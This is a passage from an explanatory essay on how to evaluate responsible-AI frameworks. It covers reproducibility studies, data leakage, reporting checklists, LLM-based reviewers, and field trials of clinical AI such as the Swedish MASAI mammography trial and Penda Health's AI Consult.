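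They also conclude that the quality of code documentation hardly matters once authors have shared the code, but this looks too strong. The team could only find documentation problems in code that had been shared, so most of these problems turned up in papers that had a good chance of reproducing anyway. Missing pieces of code also stopped the team from finishing the experiments in four papers.

Other attempts have produced very different rates. One researcher reimplemented the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and reproduced 63.5% of the papers. Gundersen and colleagues also cite three studies, in language technology, computer systems and general science, that used the original authors' materials and could repeat only 25% to 32% of the results. These rates don't show a trend because the samples and the definitions of success differ. The papers Gundersen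 and colleagues tested all predate the conference checklists, so the rate may be higher now.

AI agents can now do much of the tedious work of reproducing results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks questions it can answer only by running them. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95% with better surrounding software and corrected grading. The tasks came from papers with complete, working releases, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can follow a good release. An agent that tried to rerun RAIL Guard would lack the judge's instructions, as a person would.

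### When a rerun repeats the mistake

Rerunning a study can reproduce a wrong result exactly if the fault is in the design. The most common fault of this kind is data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the system during development. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage that affected 294 papers in 17 fields.

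Research on predicting premature birth is one of the worst cases. The REFORMS appendix cites a review of 24 papers, 21 of which had leakage. In 11 of them, the researchers had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. Premature births are rare, so researchers often add copies or artificial near-copies of those records to give the program more to learn from. If they do this before splitting the records at random, copies of the same birth end up in both sets.

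Suppose each premature birth appears five times, and a random fifth of the records goes into the test set. For any copy in the test set, the chance that the other four are there too is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. More than 99.8% of the test copies therefore have an identical copy in the training set, and the program can score well by matching them to records it was trained on.

Test data can also leak between the stages of a pipeline, because different people often build them. One team at the bank might develop a filter for harmful requests and correctly hold back 500 requests to test it. A second team, which is writing instructions for the model that repairs bad answers, needs difficult examples and studies the requests that the filter missed among those 500. The bank then tests the whole pipeline on the same 500. The filter's own test was fair, but the pipeline will look good on these requests and may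 do badly on new ones, because the second team wrote its instructions around the ones the filter missed.

This can happen even if nobody reads the test cases. If the second team tries 20 versions of its instructions on 100 test cases and keeps the best, the score will be too high even if all 20 are equally good. With a true pass rate of 80%, chance gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the team would report about 87%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the versions would tend to pass and fail the same cases.

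To prevent leakage, the bank should set aside cases that none of its teams may use until every stage is final. It also needs a record of which team used which cases, since a later reader can't reconstruct this from the code. Verma and colleagues describe no separate cases for developing RAIL Guard's judge or its check on actions. The 400 scenarios may have played no part in the design, but readers can't tell from the paper.

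Once test cases are online, companies may train future models on them, and a later rerun would then overstate how safe those models are. Authors can publish most of the cases and keep a random subset private for later tests.

Gundersen and colleagues, who study reproducibility, tested a statistical model on its own training data. They fitted it to predict, from the 20 types of problem, which of the 22 papers would reproduce, and it was right for 91% of those same papers. They explain that the sample was too small to hold any back for testing. With almost as many problem types as papers, a high score was close to inevitable.

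### Three checklists

A large conference can't rerun thousands of papers, so organisers ask authors to fill in a checklist instead. Three of them are relevant to framework papers:

| | NeurIPS paper checklist | REFORMS | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Papers submitted to NeurIPS | Studies in other sciences that use machine learning | Reports on general-purpose AI models |
| What authors report | Limitations, code, data, settings, error bars, computing resources and ethics | Target population, data sources, missing data, baselines, leakage, uncertainty and how far the results carry over | Languages and media tested, each benchmark with its metric and prompting, safety results and outside risk assessments |
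| Who checks | The paper's reviewers | The authors, unless a journal or reviewer takes it up | Nobody yet |
| Evidence that papers changed | Some, for code sharing | The appendix documents the need, not an effect | None yet |

**NeurIPS.** In 2019 the conference began a reproducibility programme with a checklist, a policy that expected authors to share code, and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues, who ran it, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about three quarters. This is the best evidence that anything in this area works. But all three parts began together, so nobody knows how much the checklist contributed. (An ablation would have been useful.)

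Authors now answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and add a short justification. A paper without the checklist faces rejection, but an honest "no" is not in itself a reason to reject. Gundersen and colleagues reviewed the checklists of several leading conferences and found that the conferences request code and data but require neither. They also cite a study in which 46% of papers claimed to release their code.

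Requests from organisers don't always change what authors do. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) searched 3,474 code repositories linked from papers at three leading conferences in 2024, including NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS has a guide that asks authors to include a licence and a list of the other software their code needs. Yet its papers' repositories were the least likely to have a licence, and no more likely than those from the other conferences to have a software list. At ICML, 95% of repositories had an introductory file, but only 39% had a software list, which can be created with a single command.

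This study is the closest thing to an audit of authors' compliance, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers examined the repositories as they stood in 2025, and authors can list the required software in other files. Many people also submit to all three conferences, so the NeurIPS guide may have improved papers at the other two. Software lists became slightly more common at ICML in 2020, when the guide appeared.

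The REFORMS recommendations cover several subjects that a framework paper should address, including baselines and the separation of training from test data. The appendix has 44 entries on poor reporting or errors in earlier research. One entry cites a review of 100 studies that claimed to predict psychiatric patients' outcomes, which found that 45 had reported only how well their models fitted the data used to build them. Such entries are good reasons to put a question on a checklist, but they don't show that authors who answer the question make fewer mistakes.

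In one study, researchers followed up 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. For 1,669 of the papers (93%), the authors did not share it. This result is a warning about any checklist that relies on authors' word, though nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the answers that AI researchers give in conference checklists.

In *EvalCards* (2025), Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues reviewed 68 papers about how researchers report AI evaluations and designed a short card for the results. They tried it by filling in cards for three models from public documents. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not tell which metric was used for any of the 13 benchmark scores. For OLMo 2, they found a single safety score averaged over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on toxicity or bias. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no specific safety results. Its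 developers had announced training in 119 languages, but the team had to look through the cited benchmarks to find that these covered 63.

The cards make gaps easy to see, with one exception. Each has a column for scores obtained with no examples in the prompt and another for alternative prompting. When the researchers did not know how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score in the second column. Readers would assume that the developer had used alternative prompting, so it would be more honest to mark the method "unknown".

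Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and say its usefulness still needs empirical validation. They propose studying whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims, and how much work the cards create. They also want each card to link to a form for disputing a result, with a named team and a deadline for its reply. Until somebody runs such a process, readers have to trust whoever fills in the card.

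### Language models as checkers

A language model could compare a checklist with the paper in seconds. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues describe offering authors such an assistant before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. Authors submitted 234 papers to it. Over 70% of those who responded to a survey found the assistant useful, and 70% planned to revise their paper or their checklist answers. However, the authors were volunteers, and those who planned revisions may not have made good ones.

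The two most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52). The researchers also found that invented justifications could improve the ratings it gave. This is a serious problem if a conference uses the assistant to catch false answers, but a minor one if authors use it to find their own omissions. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a model that only reads the paper still can't tell whether the code runs.

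Judging whether a study was worth doing is harder than checking whether it reports its settings. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

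The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one reaching 60%, so Fable 5's lead over chance is doubtful. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

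TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Before discussion and filtering, the experts' estimated agreement with each other was only 53%. The models may be better at some versions of the task, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Reviewing a finished paper also differs from choosing between plans. Even so, a journal that let a model decide whether a framework's experiments were the right ones to run would be relying on a skill that none of these models clearly showed. Language models' mixed record at suggesting missing ablations is another reason for caution.

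### Questions that the checklists leave out

Researchers could complete all three checklists for a framework paper without testing any component separately. REFORMS comes closest to what such a paper needs, but its questions suit a study with one predictive model. EvalCards are designed to describe a model separately from the service around it. A framework largely consists of that service, so most of its results have no place on the card.

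Research on reproducibility has a similar gap. Raff and colleagues sorted their 101 papers by main subject, and only about four dealt mainly with label and data quality. A framework paper that uses an LLM judge depends heavily on the quality of the judge's labels.

Six more questions would cover most of what is missing:

1. How much does each component add, alone and together with the others?
2. How often did each component run, and how many harmful cases got past all of them?
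3. Who has compared the scores with the judgement of independent experts?
4. Did one judge choose the cases, guide the repairs and grade the results?
5. How many model calls did the framework and each baseline use?
6. Which test cases did the people building each stage see?

RAIL Guard could answer the second question in part. For the third and fourth, it would have to report that no experts have checked the scores and that one system did all three jobs. Both facts are already in the paper, but a reader has to put them together from several sections.

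### Do checklists become box-ticking?

Critics argue that authors learn to give whatever answer causes the least trouble, so a checklist adds paperwork and makes weak papers look careful. The evidence from the 1,792 biomedical papers supports the critics. Advocates also have little evidence for their position. Raff and colleagues describe many articles on reproducibility as opinion pieces, most of which recommend a remedy without evidence that it works.

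Wolter and Veeramacheneni want more researchers to test their code, but they warn that a mindless campaign for testing could lead authors to withhold their code. They suggest that reviewers accept "no" as a checklist answer when there is a good reason for it. That seems right, because if authors are penalized for answering "no", some will answer falsely.

But reporting standards can work. The REFORMS appendix includes a review of missing data in educational research. The reviewers could detect missing data in 16% of studies from 1999 and in 42% of studies from 2003. They attribute the rise to better reporting after an American Psychological Association task force recommended it. The increase in shared code at NeurIPS also suggests that reporting standards can work.

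In both of these successes, readers could check whether authors had complied by testing a link to code or looking for a sentence about missing data. In the biomedical case, authors promised to do something later, and almost nobody was going to check. Checklists therefore seem most useful for what readers can verify quickly. For the rest, such as whether the code produces the published numbers, somebody has to test a sample of the answers. The sample needn't be large. If a fifth of the "yes" answers at a conference were false, a random check of 20 would find at least one false answer 99% of the time.

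A hospital or bank considering a framework can do the same with a single paper. It could follow the link to the code, install it on a clean computer and try to reproduce one number from the abstract, which should take a day or two if the release is good. If that fails, it can write to the authors, preferably before signing a contract, while they still want the business. When researchers requested the materials behind the results of 204 papers in the journal *Science*, they received replies for only 44%.

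## Testing the framework where it will be used

A hospital can rerun a framework's code and reproduce the published results without learning how the framework will perform on a busy day. Tests on prepared prompts leave out working conditions such as a queue of patients or a tired doctor who has to read the warnings. The hospital needs field evidence to judge the framework's effectiveness, meaning whether it improves care there.

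Much of the useful experience comes from medicine. Berman and colleagues suggest that responsible AI researchers learn from medicine and education, though they call both fields imperfect analogues. People in these fields have long tested changes to working practices across very different hospitals and schools.

### Five stages of field evidence

An organisation can test the framework in the field with only a few people at first, then expose more people to it once there is some reason to trust it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for medical AI devices, from pilot studies through randomised trials to surveillance after release.

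| Stage | What it can show | Main cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past cases | Which known errors the framework would have flagged | Staff time and access to records | It misses most of the errors it is meant to catch |
| Silent running beside current practice | How it copes with today's cases, missing data and peak hours | Running costs, and someone to read the hidden warnings | Warnings come too late, or there are too many false ones to read |
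| Supervised pilot | Whether staff understand it and use it, and how long that takes | Training, and a second check on each case | The framework contributes to a serious harm, or staff stop reading it |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Whether outcomes improve because of the framework | Thousands of cases and months of follow-up | Results cross a safety limit set in advance |
| Monitoring afterwards | Whether the benefit lasts | Permanent staff time | Performance falls below a set level, and staff return to the old practice |

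Replaying past cases through an AI system is easy because the outcomes are already in the records. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose breast cancer was diagnosed between screening rounds. In about a fifth of the cases, the system marked the right place and radiologists reviewing the mammograms in hindsight could see at least faint signs of cancer. But a replay can't show whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark, and a sample of only women with cancer can't be used to measure false alarms.

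In silent running, software processes live cases but hides its output from staff. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and gives them green, yellow or red warnings. The tool ran for all the clinicians, but only half could see its warnings (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

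One patient in the group without visible warnings, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts that nobody saw. Any organisation planning a silent run should therefore decide beforehand who reads the hidden warnings, how quickly, and when that person must step in. The ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, avoided part of this problem. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, but any scan the AI scored above a set level then went to a group discussion.

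A pilot tends to reveal practical faults. Penda's staff observed clinicians in every clinic and found that AI Consult slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier testing had missed. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. In the same early period, an infant with low oxygen died in the group whose clinicians were supposed to see the warnings. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible. Until a pilot has shown that warnings reach people, someone else needs to check the cases.

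Randomised introduction is the only stage that can firmly separate the framework's effect from everything else that changed. Researchers usually assign whole clinicians or clinics by lot, because a doctor who has learned from the software can't forget it for the next patient. Patients of the same doctor are not fully independent cases, so the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

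*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC*

Here *m* is the number of patients per doctor, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results of one doctor's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than those of patients picked at random) to 1 (identical). The later randomised trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), allowed for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician. Its planned 9,000 patients would therefore provide as much statistical information as about 6,000 independent ones, even though the implied ICC is only about 0.006.

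A stepped introduction suits an organisation that has already decided to adopt the framework in every department. Departments start on different dates, in random order. At each date, researchers compare the departments that have started with those still waiting, so they don't mistake a general improvement over the year for an effect of the framework.

Monitoring works best if a manager writes down in advance what would trigger a return to the old practice, such as a miss rate above 5% for two months. After a year of use, people find it easy to explain away a bad figure.

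### Why test results may not carry over

The Epic Sepsis Model failed on cases from outside its developer's own data. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that, in an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by then. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could see how badly it performed overall.

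Users also differ from testers. RAIL Guard's experiment on agents involved no people. At a bank, customers whose payments the software had blocked would phone to complain, and after enough calls someone might loosen the settings.

Staff may ignore a system that gives good advice. When Penda introduced AI Consult, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, and the share was about the same whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Other staff follow a system too readily, and the results are described below.

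The model that a framework runs on can also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography AI on past scans. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that screening had missed, the share was about 45% with both versions. An update can therefore look like a clear improvement without helping radiologists where they most need it. With language models, the same added instructions can substantially change one model's answers and leave another's unchanged, so the framework should at least go through replay and silent running again after a change of model.

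### Measuring human review

Many frameworks depend on a person to catch what the software gets wrong. LAAF's indicators for this include how often reviewers override an output, but that figure means little alone. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 letters to patients, 100 of which contain a serious error, and two teams of reviewers each change 150 letters:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters changed | 150 | 150 |
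| Serious errors corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Good letters made seriously wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Serious errors remaining | 60 | 110 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |

Team B does more harm than good, but the override rate doesn't show the difference between it and Team A. At two minutes a letter, Team A spends 2,000 minutes to remove a net 40 errors, or 50 minutes per error. A hospital can decide whether that is worth paying for only if it has measured all of these quantities.

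To know how many errors there were, the hospital needs experts to check a sample of letters independently. It can also plant errors in old cases and see how many the reviewers catch. Planting them in live cases is dangerous unless something reliably intercepts the ones reviewers miss.

The experimental evidence on human review is discouraging, though most of the studies are small. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a working system would get wrong, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to a clinic.

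An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers when working alone, but only 39% when using an AI that had failed to flag them. This matters for any framework that shows reviewers only the doubtful cases. Training may not solve the problem. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty advice still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether the course helped somewhat.

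A person working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone. In a trial of 50 doctors working on written cases, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A study of human review therefore needs to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

If staff are also the backup when the software fails, somebody should occasionally test them without it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

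### The surgical safety checklist

Medicine's best-known lesson about multi-part interventions concerns the World Health Organization's one-page surgical safety checklist. The team goes through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Among other things, they confirm who the patient is and where to operate, check on antibiotics and count the sponges.

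*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. The study followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. These were large gains for little money, and health authorities soon began to require the checklist.

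From 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. With more than 100,000 operations in each period, the study was the largest of the 13 reviewed in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

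One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The nearly perfect compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that the checklist had probably failed because teams had not really used it, and that three months was too little time to learn how. If so, the Ontario study tested the effect of ordering teams to use a checklist rather than the effect of using one.

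Another explanation is that the eight-hospital study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so anything else that improved during the same months would have added to the apparent effect. The hospitals had volunteered, and their staff knew that researchers were watching. After the change, only about 57% of patients received all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked, up from 34%, which seems a modest change in behaviour to have nearly halved deaths. (Later writers sometimes forget the design. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* describes the study behind the 47% fall in deaths as randomised, which it was not.)

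Ontario's hospitals also started with a death rate about half that of the eight hospitals, so they may have had fewer preventable deaths. Many of their teams may already have been doing most of the checks out of habit.

A true reduction in deaths of just under 20% would fit both results, so they conflict less than they appear to. The first study recorded roughly 56 deaths before the change and 32 after it. Even if the patients are treated as independent, those counts are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 17% to 65%. Ontario's confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

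Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes mixed results, sometimes within the same hospital. In an American study of 6,935 operations, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, which would have looked like a clear success if reported alone. But infections overall barely changed, and those after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though that rise could be chance.

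The strongest evidence for the checklist comes from a stepped introduction at two Norwegian hospitals, where Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) drew lots to decide when surgical specialties would start using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not significantly. So the checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but a legal requirement doesn't ensure that they will. A hospital that adopts LAAF's layer of human review by sending staff a memo is in much the same position as Ontario, because a memo doesn't ensure that staff will carry out the review properly.

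### Guidance on complex interventions

Britain's Medical Research Council has published guidance on complex interventions since 2000. The current version is *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021). An intervention can be complex because it has several parts, requires new skills or behaviour from several groups of people, or lets each site adapt it. Most responsible AI frameworks are complex in all three ways.

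The guidance describes four phases: developing or choosing the intervention, testing feasibility, evaluating it and implementing it. Researchers can move back and forth between them. In every phase they should ask the same six things:

- How does the intervention interact with its setting?
- What is the programme theory, meaning the account of how the parts should lead to the result, and under what conditions?
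- Have the people who will use it or live with it had a say?
- What are the most important remaining uncertainties?
- Does the intervention need changes before going further?
- Are the benefits worth the resources?

The guidance also widens the aim of evaluation beyond whether an intervention works on average. A hospital manager may care more about how it works, for whom, and what else changes as a result.

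A programme theory would be the easiest item for framework papers to add. For LAAF's human review layer, it might say that the clinician has time to read the draft, notices an unsupported sentence, has the authority to remove it, and does so before anyone acts on it. Researchers can measure each step. If clinicians notice the errors but send the draft anyway because the clinic is running late, more staff might help, but better training will not.

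Feasibility studies also deserve more attention, because they let researchers find out that a full trial would fail before paying for one. Before starting a feasibility study, researchers should set criteria for going on to a full trial, for instance that at least 70% of staff use the framework and that researchers can follow up 80% of patients.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has a clear human baseline because two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the riskier scans for the radiologists to see.

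The researchers published the results in stages, in Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*; Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*; and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

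| Published | Outcome per 1,000 women | With AI | Two readers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first 80,033 women | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| 2025, all women | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| 2026, all women | Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The 2023 analysis was a safety check. The researchers had decided beforehand that detection with AI had to exceed 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it was twice that, so they continued. In 2025 they reported that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

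The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and are often more aggressive. The number of cancers found would not have been enough, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the arrangement narrowly passed.

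News reports went further, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduces diagnoses between screenings by 12%. There were 82 of these interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The reported increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening caught 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group. But the groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. Many of the remaining 65 are probably cancers that the usual readers would have found at a later round, and finding them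 sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Some may be cancers that would never have troubled the patient, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths.

MASAI is still far better evidence than nearly any responsible AI framework has. But it tested only one AI system, in one country, on one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. It also tested the risk scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so nobody can tell which of them led to the extra cancers being found. The main result came nearly five years after the first woman was screened, which is a long time in AI. Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that health services should adopt such tools cautiously and monitor them continuously.

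### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is closer to the frameworks discussed so far, because it uses a general language model (GPT-4o) to catch errors in all kinds of cases. Most patients at Penda's clinics see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom and colleagues randomly gave half the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. They report 39,849 visits, though the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.

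A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. With AI Consult, treatment errors were 13% less common and diagnostic errors 16% less common. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% without it and 29% with it.

These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was low (kappa = 0.22). They rated visits from the written notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two OpenAI models that rated the same kind of notes found even larger falls in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because a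 language model had already checked the notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Every officer who answered the survey said that the tool improved care, but more than a third of those with access to it didn't respond. At the eight-day follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and the clinics reached fewer than 40% of patients.

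Some patient outcomes can look better when care is worse. Patients were less likely to look for care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine. A framework that cut needless antibiotics might do badly on that measure.

How Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered as much as the software. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually and told each officer how often they acted on warnings compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group, compared with 40% among officers who couldn't see the warnings, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%. The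 two estimates' intervals overlap, so the growth is likely but not certain.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed almost immediately. It randomised 103 officers at 16 clinics, enrolled 9,691 patients and tracked them for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

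Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the rest. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the favourable estimate then depends on a statistical model.

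The result is inconclusive about small benefits. The researchers planned the study to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, assuming the same design effect. They cite an estimate that detecting effects on deaths and hospital stays would take over 100,000. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely.

The trial did confirm that notes improved. It also produced unusually good data on how people respond to warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. (An audit of a previous version had found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases, but by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%.) Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought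 the officer's choice was justified in just 28.4%.

Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. As in Ontario, a null result could mean that the software does little for patients or that staff didn't make full use of it, and the trial can't separate these explanations. Randomising the coaching as well as the tool, in a factorial design, would be one way to do so.

A single case can still be persuasive. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, an officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits the tool with prompting a referral for a suspected heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. The story may well be accurate, and such cases are consistent with the trial, because a rare success hardly changes an average across thousands of patients. But the story doesn't show how often the tool distracts someone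 from a problem.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals have reporting guidelines for each kind of study, and three of them suit frameworks that use AI:

| Guideline | Type of study | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small, early studies with real users and patients | Who the users are and how they learned the system, how often they followed or overrode it, malfunctions, harms, and changes made to the system during the study |
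| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The exact version, the data it needs and how staff handle poor data, the skills users need, how the output affects decisions, and an analysis of errors |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies that develop or test language models in healthcare | The model and its date, the prompts and settings, the data, how people judged the outputs, and the level of human oversight |

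DECIDE-AI covers a stage that most framework papers skip, between a test on prepared cases and a large trial. It treats the software and its users as one system, so a paper that reports only the software's accuracy omits much of what DECIDE-AI requires.

Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, and their paper is a good example of clear reporting. They name the version of GPT-4o and its settings, publish the full prompt, explain what officers saw on screen and break down the errors in the tool's advice. They also disclose that a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Following a guideline doesn't make a study sound, but it would have been much harder to work out why the Kenyan result was inconclusive if they had left out how officers responded to the alerts.

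### When a trial isn't feasible

Some organisations are too small for a trial, and some harms are too rare for a trial to detect. If an employer must comply with a new law by a certain date, it can't withhold the framework from half its staff.

The simplest substitute is to compare changes over time in places with and without the framework. Suppose a bank introduces the framework at some of its branches, and serious errors in loan decisions there fall from 8% to 5%, while at the other branches they fall from 8% to 6%. The best estimate of the framework's effect is then a reduction of one percentage point, not three. This assumes that error rates at both sets of branches would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the bank can partly check by looking at earlier years. The first surgical checklist study would have been much more convincing with such a comparison.

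When everyone starts using the framework on the same day, researchers can at least check monthly figures from the year or two before to see whether outcomes were already improving. If the framework applies only to cases above a certain risk score, they can compare cases just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should otherwise be very similar.

Studies of ordinary use can also cover far more people than most trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed Germany's screening programme, where radiologists chose whether to use AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites non-randomised studies in which screening with AI support found 17% and 18% more cancers. The Swedish trial also found more cancers with AI support, which makes these results more believable. Without the trial,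 it would be hard to rule out that more careful radiologists or easier scans explained the difference.

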